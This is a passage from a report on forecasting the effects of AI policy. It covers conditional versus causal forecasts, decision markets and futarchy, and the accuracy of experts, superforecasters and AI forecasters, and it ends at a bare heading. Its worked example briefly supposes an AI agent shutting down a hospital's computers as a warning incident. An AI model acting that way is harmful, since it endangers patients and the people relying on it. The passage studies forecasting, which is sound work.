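Newer commercial software is designed to prevent some of these errors. FutureSearch forecasts what happens if the condition holds and what happens if it doesn't in a single run, because separate runs might produce inconsistent forecasts. The company's guide gives no evidence that this makes either forecast more accurate.

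Consistency checks are more useful for distant questions than for ones that resolve soon, where a ministry can wait and score the models. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by 2028, so that people could compare models without waiting for the answers. A model that fails many of these checks is probably a poor choice for forecasting the 2030s, but passing them is weak evidence that its forecasts are right.

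## Separating what a policy signals from what it causes

Conditional forecasts can pass every consistency check and still lead a government to reject a law that works. Legislatures often pass safety laws because something has gone wrong. The chance of harm given that a law passes therefore reflects both the trouble that led to the law and the law's effect on it.

### A good law that looks harmful

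Suppose a legislature may pass a law this year that requires safety tests for advanced AI. There is a 30 per cent chance of a warning incident first, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers. The law has an 80 per cent chance of passing after an incident and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The chance of serious harm over the next ten years depends on both the incident and the law:

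| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| After an incident | 10% | 15% |
| No incident | 2% | 3% |

The law cuts the risk by a third in either case. Now imagine 10,000 equally likely futures:

| | Law passes | Harm in these futures | Law fails | Harm in these futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an incident | 2,400 | 240 | 600 | 90 |
| No incident | 700 | 14 | 6,300 | 189 |
| All futures | 3,100 | 254 | 6,900 | 279 |

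Harm occurs in 254 of the 3,100 futures with the law, or 8.2 per cent, and in 279 of the 6,900 without it, or 4.0 per cent. Anyone who reads the difference between these two conditional forecasts as the law's effect will conclude that the law doubles the risk.

We can find the law's real effect by keeping the incidents fixed and comparing what happens when all 10,000 futures have the law with what happens when none do. With the law, harm occurs in 300 of the futures with an incident and 140 of those without, or 4.4 per cent of all futures. Without the law, the figures are 450 and 210, or 6.6 per cent. Passing the law therefore cuts the risk by 2.2 percentage points.

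Both pairs of numbers are correct, and which pair to use depends on the decision. An insurer who knows only that the law has passed should use 8.2 per cent, because there is a 77 per cent chance that the law followed an incident. A legislator deciding how to vote should use 4.4 and 6.6 per cent. In statistical notation, the insurer wants P(harm | law) and the legislator wants P(harm | do(law)).

If the legislator votes after an incident, the conditional forecasts of harm are 10 per cent with the law and 15 per cent without it. These are also the causal forecasts, provided that nothing else affects both the vote and the harm. Conditional and causal forecasts differ most when people forecast years ahead, before anyone knows why a law might pass, as is usual in disputes about AI.

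A forecast conditional on a policy can also reflect what the policy would reveal about the circumstances behind it. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, considers bets on Tesla's share price if the company fires Elon Musk. A low forecast price might mean only that the company would fire him if the shares collapsed. In another of Dynomight's examples, a US no-fly zone over Ukraine would raise forecasts of nuclear war partly because it would suggest that the president was willing to take other risks. Similarly, if a government suddenly bans an AI model, forecasters may reasonably suspect that officials have seen alarming test results.

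### Futarchy and the two coins

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes using betting markets to choose policies. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare. Traders would bet on what that measure would be if a policy passed and if it was rejected. If the first estimate was clearly higher, the policy would become law. Hanson expects markets to make good use of what experts know, because people who bet badly lose money and eventually stop.

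The organisers refund all bets on whichever case doesn't happen. In the example, a contract that pays $1 if harm occurs, with a refund if the law doesn't pass, is worth 8.2 cents. The same contract with a refund if the law does pass is worth 4.0 cents, so a legislature that follows these prices will reject a good law.

Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he agrees that a decision-maker wants to know what each option would cause, and that the markets estimate something else. He thinks the two differ only if the decision-maker uses information that the prices don't reflect, so one remedy is to let market prices determine the decision.

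Dynomight replies that the bias can survive even then. In Dynomight's example, people bet on whether each of two coins will land heads, and the organisers flip only the coin whose contracts cost more. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails, so A is slightly better. But if traders expect to learn which way B always lands before the market closes, a contract on B is almost risk-free. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, and the organisers will flip A and refund bets on B.

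Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close.

Dynomight then described a version in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day, the organisers are equally likely to close the market without warning or to reveal the truth about B, and usually they do neither. If U is the fair price of a contract on B before anyone knows the truth, then

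U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U), which gives U = 0.74.

The first half covers a market that closes before the reveal. In the second half, the market closes after the reveal, and U is the refund if B always lands tails. B's price of 74 cents is well above A's 60, so the organisers flip the wrong coin if the market closes early. This mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But B would still be priced above A if its chance of landing heads were as low as 43 per cent, and the mistake would then lower the chance of heads by 17 points.

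Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both versions because, in each, traders set a price before new information arrives and someone decides. To avoid this, he advises decision-makers to announce that they are about to decide, and to let people who know what they know trade freely. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he suggests opening a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

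Hanson seems to be right about the cause. If the legislature votes the moment the market closes and looks only at the prices, no incident can happen between the close and the vote, and the contracts will trade at 4.4 and 6.6 cents. But a government would find his conditions hard to meet. A bill can take months to pass, with news arriving throughout, and a security agency would probably refuse to publish its secret test results or let its staff bet on them.

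Dynomight also proves that no payout rule solves the problem if the organisers cancel bets whenever the final price is too low, because no trader's payout then depends on what would have happened in the cancelled case. Two traders who disagree only about that case will bid the same amount, even though they disagree about how good the option is. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people give the prices some weight but treat them with some suspicion, as they would other observational statistics.

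### Leaving some decisions to chance

If a dice roll decides whether a law passes, forecasters can't infer anything from its passing about incidents or what officials privately know. Bets that count only when the dice decide should therefore produce forecasts of what the law would cause.

Randomness also removes an incentive to bet dishonestly. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 per cent chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 per cent. If the expert honestly raises A's price to 70, the manager still hires B, and the bets on A earn nothing. The expert does better by also pushing B's price below 70, because the manager then hires A, the worse developer, and the correction to A's price pays off.

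Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honest forecasts properly only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their simplest method divides each payment by the probability of the chosen option. If that option had a 5 per cent chance, the organisers multiply the payments by 20. The organisers can make a bad option as unlikely as they want, but their maximum possible loss grows as its probability shrinks.

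The post *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes making the choice at random 0.1 per cent of the time and refunding everyone otherwise. Market prices could then reflect what traders know about causes, and the decision-maker could use those prices in the other 99.9 per cent of cases. But few traders will study a question that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting, so the organisers would have to offer $10 million to match an ordinary subsidy of $10,000. The post suggests paying a little over $10,000 for an insurance-like service that would provide the $10 million when a market counts. One commenter proposed running 1,000 markets on the same money and letting one of them count. Another objected that traders could earn more by buying government bonds. The scheme also works only for choices that the organiser controls, so it can't be used to randomise whether Apple files a lawsuit, for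 example.

Dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides the policy. Otherwise, the decision-maker chooses freely. For the safety law, this would block a good law one time in 40, adding about 0.06 percentage points to the risk of harm, compared with the 2.2 points added when the legislature misreads the prices and rejects the law. The bigger obstacle is that voters are unlikely to accept a coin toss on whether AI companies must test their models.

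Hanson suggests a gentler approach, randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes the system would otherwise adopt. In the example, the legislature wants the law in 3,100 futures. If it randomly dropped the law in some of these, harm would follow in 12.3 per cent of them, compared with 8.2 per cent where the law went ahead. The market would correctly show that the law cuts the risk by a third in the futures where legislators want it. But the bets on what happens without the law must cover only random rejections, as a commenter on Hanson's post noticed. If they cover every future without the law, the price is about 4.2 cents, and the law looks harmful again.

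*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a way to avoid choosing options at random. The decision-maker keeps some evidence about how good an option is private and pays experts for predicting that evidence. The experts' pay doesn't depend on the decision, so the decision-maker can always choose the best option. Wang and Pfeiffer tested this in a simulation with two options, in which each piece of evidence was right two-thirds of the time. It would be much harder to find private evidence that tracks the effect of an AI law as reliably.

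### Asking for the effect directly

A ministry with a few trusted advisers doesn't need a market, because it can ask them what a policy would do. The wording has to stop them from guessing why the policy passed. The ministry could ask, "Suppose a lottery selects this law from a list of proposals on 1 March, whatever has happened by then. How likely is serious harm within ten years?" It then asks the same question for a lottery that selects nothing. It should also state what else stays the same, such as the budget for enforcement and other laws on AI.

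Another approach is to ask about common causes, which affect both the policy and the outcome. The incident is the only common cause in the example, so advisers forecast harm for all four combinations of incident and law. The analyst then weights these forecasts by the 30 per cent chance of an incident, which gives 4.4 per cent with the law (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2) and 6.6 per cent without it (0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 3). The earlier forecast of 8.2 per cent with the law was misleading because it weighted incidents at 77 per cent, their share of futures with the law, instead of 30 per cent.

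Real policies share many causes with the outcomes being forecast, and ten yes-or-no causes make 1,024 combinations. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks it would be crazy to ask people for that many forecasts but fairly cheap to ask AI systems. He reports that at least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. A forecaster can also leave out an important cause because nobody has thought of it.

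The analyst should hold fixed only what the policy can't change. Suppose that passing the law now would cut the chance of an incident from 30 to 10 per cent, and that the risk of harm with the law is 10 per cent if there is an incident and 2 per cent if there isn't. The overall risk of harm with the law would then be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 per cent. An analyst who held the chance of an incident at 30 per cent would get 4.4 per cent and miss almost half of the benefit.

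FutureSearch builds this distinction into its software with two separate tools. It recommends its conditional tool for questions about how the world turns out, such as when the US government will lift a restriction on an AI model if the reason for it was a real risk of foreign access. For choices the user controls, such as how much to fund a project, it offers a decision tool that forecasts the outcome of each option under stated assumptions about the intervention. Having to choose a tool at least makes users specify which kind of question they are asking. The labour ministry would use the decision tool for its retraining system and the conditional tool for the pace of AI progress.

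### Forecasts of what policies would do

The economists' survey is one of the few large studies to collect forecasts of what AI policies would cause. Besides retraining, Karger and colleagues asked about modernised unemployment insurance, a universal basic income, a job guarantee, a tax on computing power, and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure.

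Economists expected labour force participation to fall by roughly 3.5 points by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, and they expected retraining to add back one point, a little under a third of the loss. They also expected retraining to add 0.2 points to economic growth, which tied with the Manhattan Project for the largest effect on growth. Universal basic income was the only policy they expected to reduce participation substantially, by two points.

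These forecasts don't settle which policies are worth having. Some people would count it as a benefit if a basic income let parents leave jobs they disliked. Among economists, 72 per cent supported retraining and only 14 per cent supported a job guarantee, compared with 57 per cent of the public who favored a job guarantee. The two groups may expect different effects from it or want different things.

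Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, about epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. The outcome was an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave these forecasts:

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
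| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the model safeguards consisted of keeping the most capable models proprietary and protecting them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. The screening measure would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. Together, the measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the risk. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation, which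 a government could compare with the cost.

This comparison is valid only if the experts read the safeguards as something a government imposes. They estimated the risk "conditional on" the safeguards, which could also mean the risk in futures where governments happen to adopt them. Governments might well do so after a frightening near miss, and then 0.4 per cent would understate the safeguards' benefit.

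The rise to 1.5 per cent is similarly ambiguous. When the study came out, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists, which most participants hadn't expected until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecasts implied that the median expert should then have put the risk at about 1.5 per cent. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, but the median was still 0.3 per cent. The two groups of respondents differed, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps the experts in the first study had treated the test as a sign of much wider abilities, and people were less worried when a model passed it without obviously having them.

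### How to score a causal forecast

If a government adopts retraining, nobody will see what participation would have been without it, so nobody can score the economists' forecast directly. Forecasters can still build a track record on causal questions by predicting the results of randomised trials, which compare two groups that differ only by chance and by the treatment.

Parry and colleagues studied a trial of this kind. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It chose at random who could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Beforehand, the 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

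| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the trial found no significant effect. The superforecasters came closest, though the groups of forecasters were small. The result may not hold for today's much stronger models, but it shows that people who know a subject well can badly misjudge the effect of an intervention less than a year ahead. That is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of what a law would do over decades.

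Knowing the effect on novices didn't change forecasts of the wider danger much. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A trial can measure one step in a causal chain, but forecasters still have to judge the other steps.

Nobody can run a trial on a war or a national law, but researchers can replay a simulated one. IARPA, the agency behind the 2011 forecasting tournament, did this in FOCUS, a programme on counterfactual forecasting. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave July 2018 as the expected start date. A counterfactual forecast estimates what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Analysts make such estimates whenever they draw lessons from a failure, and usually nobody can check them. In FOCUS, hundreds of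 people made predictions about complex simulations, where researchers could change one action and see what followed. IARPA says FOCUS helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but its summary gives no figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute is now doing something similar for AI forecasters with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), computer-controlled civilisations play 60 turns, and a forecaster reads a report on their cities, treasuries, technologies and wars. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, and continue the game from there. They score the forecasts for the changed world against what happens in it.

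So far the researchers have tried two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic, and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine AI models they tested scored better when told about the change, by 0.013 to 0.062 on their measure. They also gave one model the conditional wording without making a real change. Its score barely moved, so the wording alone doesn't explain its gain.

The game could also show whether forecasters confuse signals with causes. A civilisation has to discover the republic before it can adopt it, so those that become republics by themselves may already be ahead in science and might grow quickly even if the form of government did nothing for them. Researchers could play many games and compare these natural republics with civilisations that they had switched by force. A good forecaster should give different answers for the two groups. Lee and colleagues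 plan to collect the natural cases but have not yet released them, and they call the two forced changes demonstrations, not a full test.

Alexander, who described the Freeciv work in November 2026, accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but he sees no obvious reason why the gap between a forecaster's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should differ between the two. One reason it might differ is that Freeciv's rules never change and its opponents follow fixed programs, while companies and voters react to a new law in ways that its drafters never considered. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another Freeciv-based test, also includes questions about each civilisation's hidden attitudes, which might help show whether a forecaster who gets an effect right understands why it happens.

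The labour ministry can run a simpler test. It can try out its retraining system on a few thousand workers chosen at random from a larger group, and ask its advisers beforehand how much more often those workers will find work than the rest of the group. When it later asks about the national programme, it should give more weight to the advisers whose trial forecasts were closest. The trial alone won't settle how much the national programme would raise employment, because retrained workers may take jobs that other people would have had, and a small trial can't show how often that would happen nationwide.

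## How accurate the forecasters are

The labour ministry can test its own advisers on a trial that finishes within months. For forecasts of 2035 or 2050, it needs to know how accurate forecasters have been over longer periods, on conditional questions, and on AI. There is good evidence on how accurate they are on ordinary questions that resolve within about two years, but much less on the other three.

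### Tournaments over a year or two

The first superforecasters came from a tournament in IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which ran from 2011 to 2015. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, four things beat a simple average of the crowd: finding the most accurate people, training forecasters, putting them in teams, and giving some forecasts more weight than others. Averaging helped even the best forecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts had an error score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for regular forecasters.

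The same paper gives reasons not to expect this accuracy everywhere. Researchers chose the superforecasters, about 1.5 per cent of a group of volunteers, because they had already been accurate. Most ministerial advisers have never passed such a test. The tournament questions were also unusually clear, and "Will AI disrupt the labour market?" is far vaguer than any of them.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

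Old long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the research on forecasting, points out that many were too imprecise to judge and that others can only be checked against figures that may no longer be reliable or public.

Philip Tetlock collected one of the few sets of long-range forecasts that researchers can score. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The event in question had happened within 25 years for 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent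 of the border questions.

| | Average Brier score | Discrimination at 5 years | Discrimination at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.034 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, experts | 0.097 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Discrimination is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The discrimination figures come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators. The nuclear experts could still tell likely cases from unlikely ones 25 years ahead. On average they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a little over 70 per cent each, while the other forecasters gave them a little over 50 per cent. Experts on borders did no better than anyone else.

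One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, suggests that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious. To build nuclear weapons, a country needs certain technology and leaders who want them, and a specialist can check for both. Borders change for many different local reasons, so expertise helps less in predicting them. By this reasoning, experts should be more useful for forecasting what AI can do, which has followed fairly steady trends, than for forecasting how voters and governments will respond.

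According to the reply, a decision-maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year nuclear forecast reached 30 per cent, also the ministry's break-even probability, would have caught 82 per cent of real cases and acted needlessly in 4 per cent of the others. But the event happened for only one of the 42 five-year questions, the 1997 question about Pakistan. Eleven nuclear experts took part that year, so the 82 per cent probably means that nine of them gave Pakistan at least 30 per cent.

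The study's results are fragile. Most people spent about an hour on all the nuclear questions and had to round to the nearest 10 per cent, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The experts also thought it slightly more likely than not that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues note that if Iran had done so and other countries had followed, the experts' advantage would have disappeared.

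### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to forecast further ahead is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The institute then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate and another round of forecasts. It offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

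A catastrophe, in this tournament, meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters and experts were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. Their forecast was then at least 1.5 per cent, still only about half of what the experts forecast without that assumption. So the two groups disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be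 as well as when it would arrive.

Four months of argument changed neither side's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence impartially. They think people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding could also have another explanation, since someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

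Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format for how little people changed their minds. They were reading hastily written notes from near-strangers and often waited more than a week for a reply. But in the adversarial collaboration the following spring, people talked by video and still hardly changed their minds, so the format probably wasn't the main obstacle.

The two medians also depend on who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Wording can also matter at such low probabilities. In a separate survey, members of the public gave risks of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds than in percentages. An institute employee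 expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats these forecasts as the gold standard for the risk of a biological catastrophe, while warning that they may be wrong. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the long-range ones to opinion polls. Both descriptions seem fair, because there is no better poll of people who have spent months thinking about the question.

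### The first results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute could start to score the participants. Four of the results concerned AI. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

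| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If we multiply the ratios between the columns, the four results together were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. This would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent, but all four went the same way largely because language models improved quickly. If we treat them as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four.

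The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than took place, and the experts were again further off. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

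Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. They easily beat a sample of the educated public, but as individuals they couldn't beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

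The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their level of worry about the long run were all close to zero. A minister therefore can't use accuracy scores to choose between estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent for the risk of extinction from AI. This may change after the next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

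### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

If a condition fails, the question lapses and nobody gets a score. The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 per cent chance. With conditions that unlikely, an organiser would need about 360 questions to get 50 scored answers, and the conditions would have to be unrelated. If all 360 questions assume rapid AI progress, they will either all lapse or all count, and the organiser will at best learn how well people forecast in one kind of future.

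The questions that can be scored are also unrepresentative. Conditions that come true are mostly ones people expected, so the scores provide little evidence about how well anyone reasons about surprising futures. If the conditions are policies, governments will have adopted mainly those that looked promising, and a forecaster with an excellent record on adopted policies may be much worse at judging rejected ones.

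Ana and Ben disagree mainly about what rapid AI progress would do to jobs, and that disagreement can go untested if their forecasts for rapid progress lapse. Suppose progress isn't rapid and there are no large job losses. Ana had given the losses a 10 per cent chance in that case and Ben 5 per cent, so their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0025, and both look like good forecasters. If progress had been rapid, Ana's forecast would have been 70 per cent and Ben's 15 per cent, and the same lack of large job losses would have given them scores of 0.49 and 0.02.

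### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters feedback on questions that won't resolve for decades. Karger and colleagues described it in their 2022 proposal for improving judgments of existential risk. Organisers randomly assign elite forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The results are available within days, even for a question about 2100. The method also works for questions that events can never settle, such as which indicator question is most informative.

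Reciprocal scoring rests on the hope that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the right answer, since they will be trying to do the same. This fails if the teams collude, or if everyone settles on an easy answer such as 50 per cent to save effort, so the rules have to make both impractical. On questions that resolve soon, reciprocal scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy scores.

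Scoring forecasters on how well they predict the superforecasters' answer rewards them for sharing the group's mistakes. For example, a forecaster who in 2022 gave AI a 30 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 would have scored very poorly by reporting that belief, and better by saying 2 per cent.

In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the subject better, or people with typical views may find it easier to guess what others think. We won't know which until more of the long-range questions resolve.

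### AI forecasters

AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Half of each system's score comes from questions that computers generate from data series such as share prices, and half from questions posted on prediction markets and forecasting sites.

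In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were modestly ahead of the best model. They noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison with the best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap this large would often appear by chance between equally good forecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

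In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the benchmark compares them with today's AI only through a statistical adjustment. They also worked mostly alone, although teams do better. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people answered each question, while even Good Judgment's basic projects use at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

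Good Judgment also suspects some systems of copying the market's forecasts. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 those forecasts, the model's answers correlated with them at 0.994. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none clearly beat the market price it had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Results on market questions therefore don't show that AI systems or superforecasters have good judgment of their own.

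Another test, Metaculus's FutureEval, collects new human forecasts every season and compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' "large margin" in July, before the spring results came out.

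A review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, concludes that nobody has tested claims that AI forecasters match human ones rigorously enough to rule out luck, or leaks in which a model finds the answer in its sources. Superforecasters at their best may well still be ahead. But they are expensive, and de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For most questions about the next few months, the ministry would lose little by asking an AI system instead.

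Conditional questions call for more caution. Alexander reports that around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than the average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark to find out.

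### A dashboard of AI forecasts

In September 2026, the institute nevertheless began publishing AI forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute compares their forecasts with those of its expert panel from May and June, which answered similar but not identical questions:

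| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | AIRO | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts of total risk are higher than the experts', and nearly all of the difference is in AI risk. Subtracting AI risk from the total leaves a little over 2 per cent for other causes by 2050 in both sets of forecasts.

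The forecasts behind the median differ a lot. Opus 5's forecast for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1.5 per cent, which is below the experts' median, while GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5 per cent. Two of the four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so they may share errors that averaging won't remove. Doing well on ForecastBench also doesn't show that a model can forecast an unprecedented event decades ahead, and the models have no better record than the experts on such questions. The models' clearest advantage is that the institute can repeat the exercise whenever there is news.

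AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts what the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, will be in six months. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. An increase of that size would raise a probability of 0.47 per cent to about 0.67 per cent.

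This factor is much smaller than the one in the expert panel's forecasts, where a catastrophe by 2030 was more than 12 times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. But the panel compared two extreme paths to 2030, while AIRO's condition is a moderate surprise over six months. AIRO's condition also has the advantage of resolving soon. If the best score in March 2027 is near the models' 75th percentile, the institute can ask the same models again and see whether their forecasts rise by a factor of about 1.42.

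The dashboard's accompanying white paper contains preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. A government should rely on these even less than on the headline figures, because AI did poorly on conditional questions a year earlier. The government would also need to know whether the models were forecasting a policy's effects or what its adoption would signal about other conditions.

### The record on AI progress

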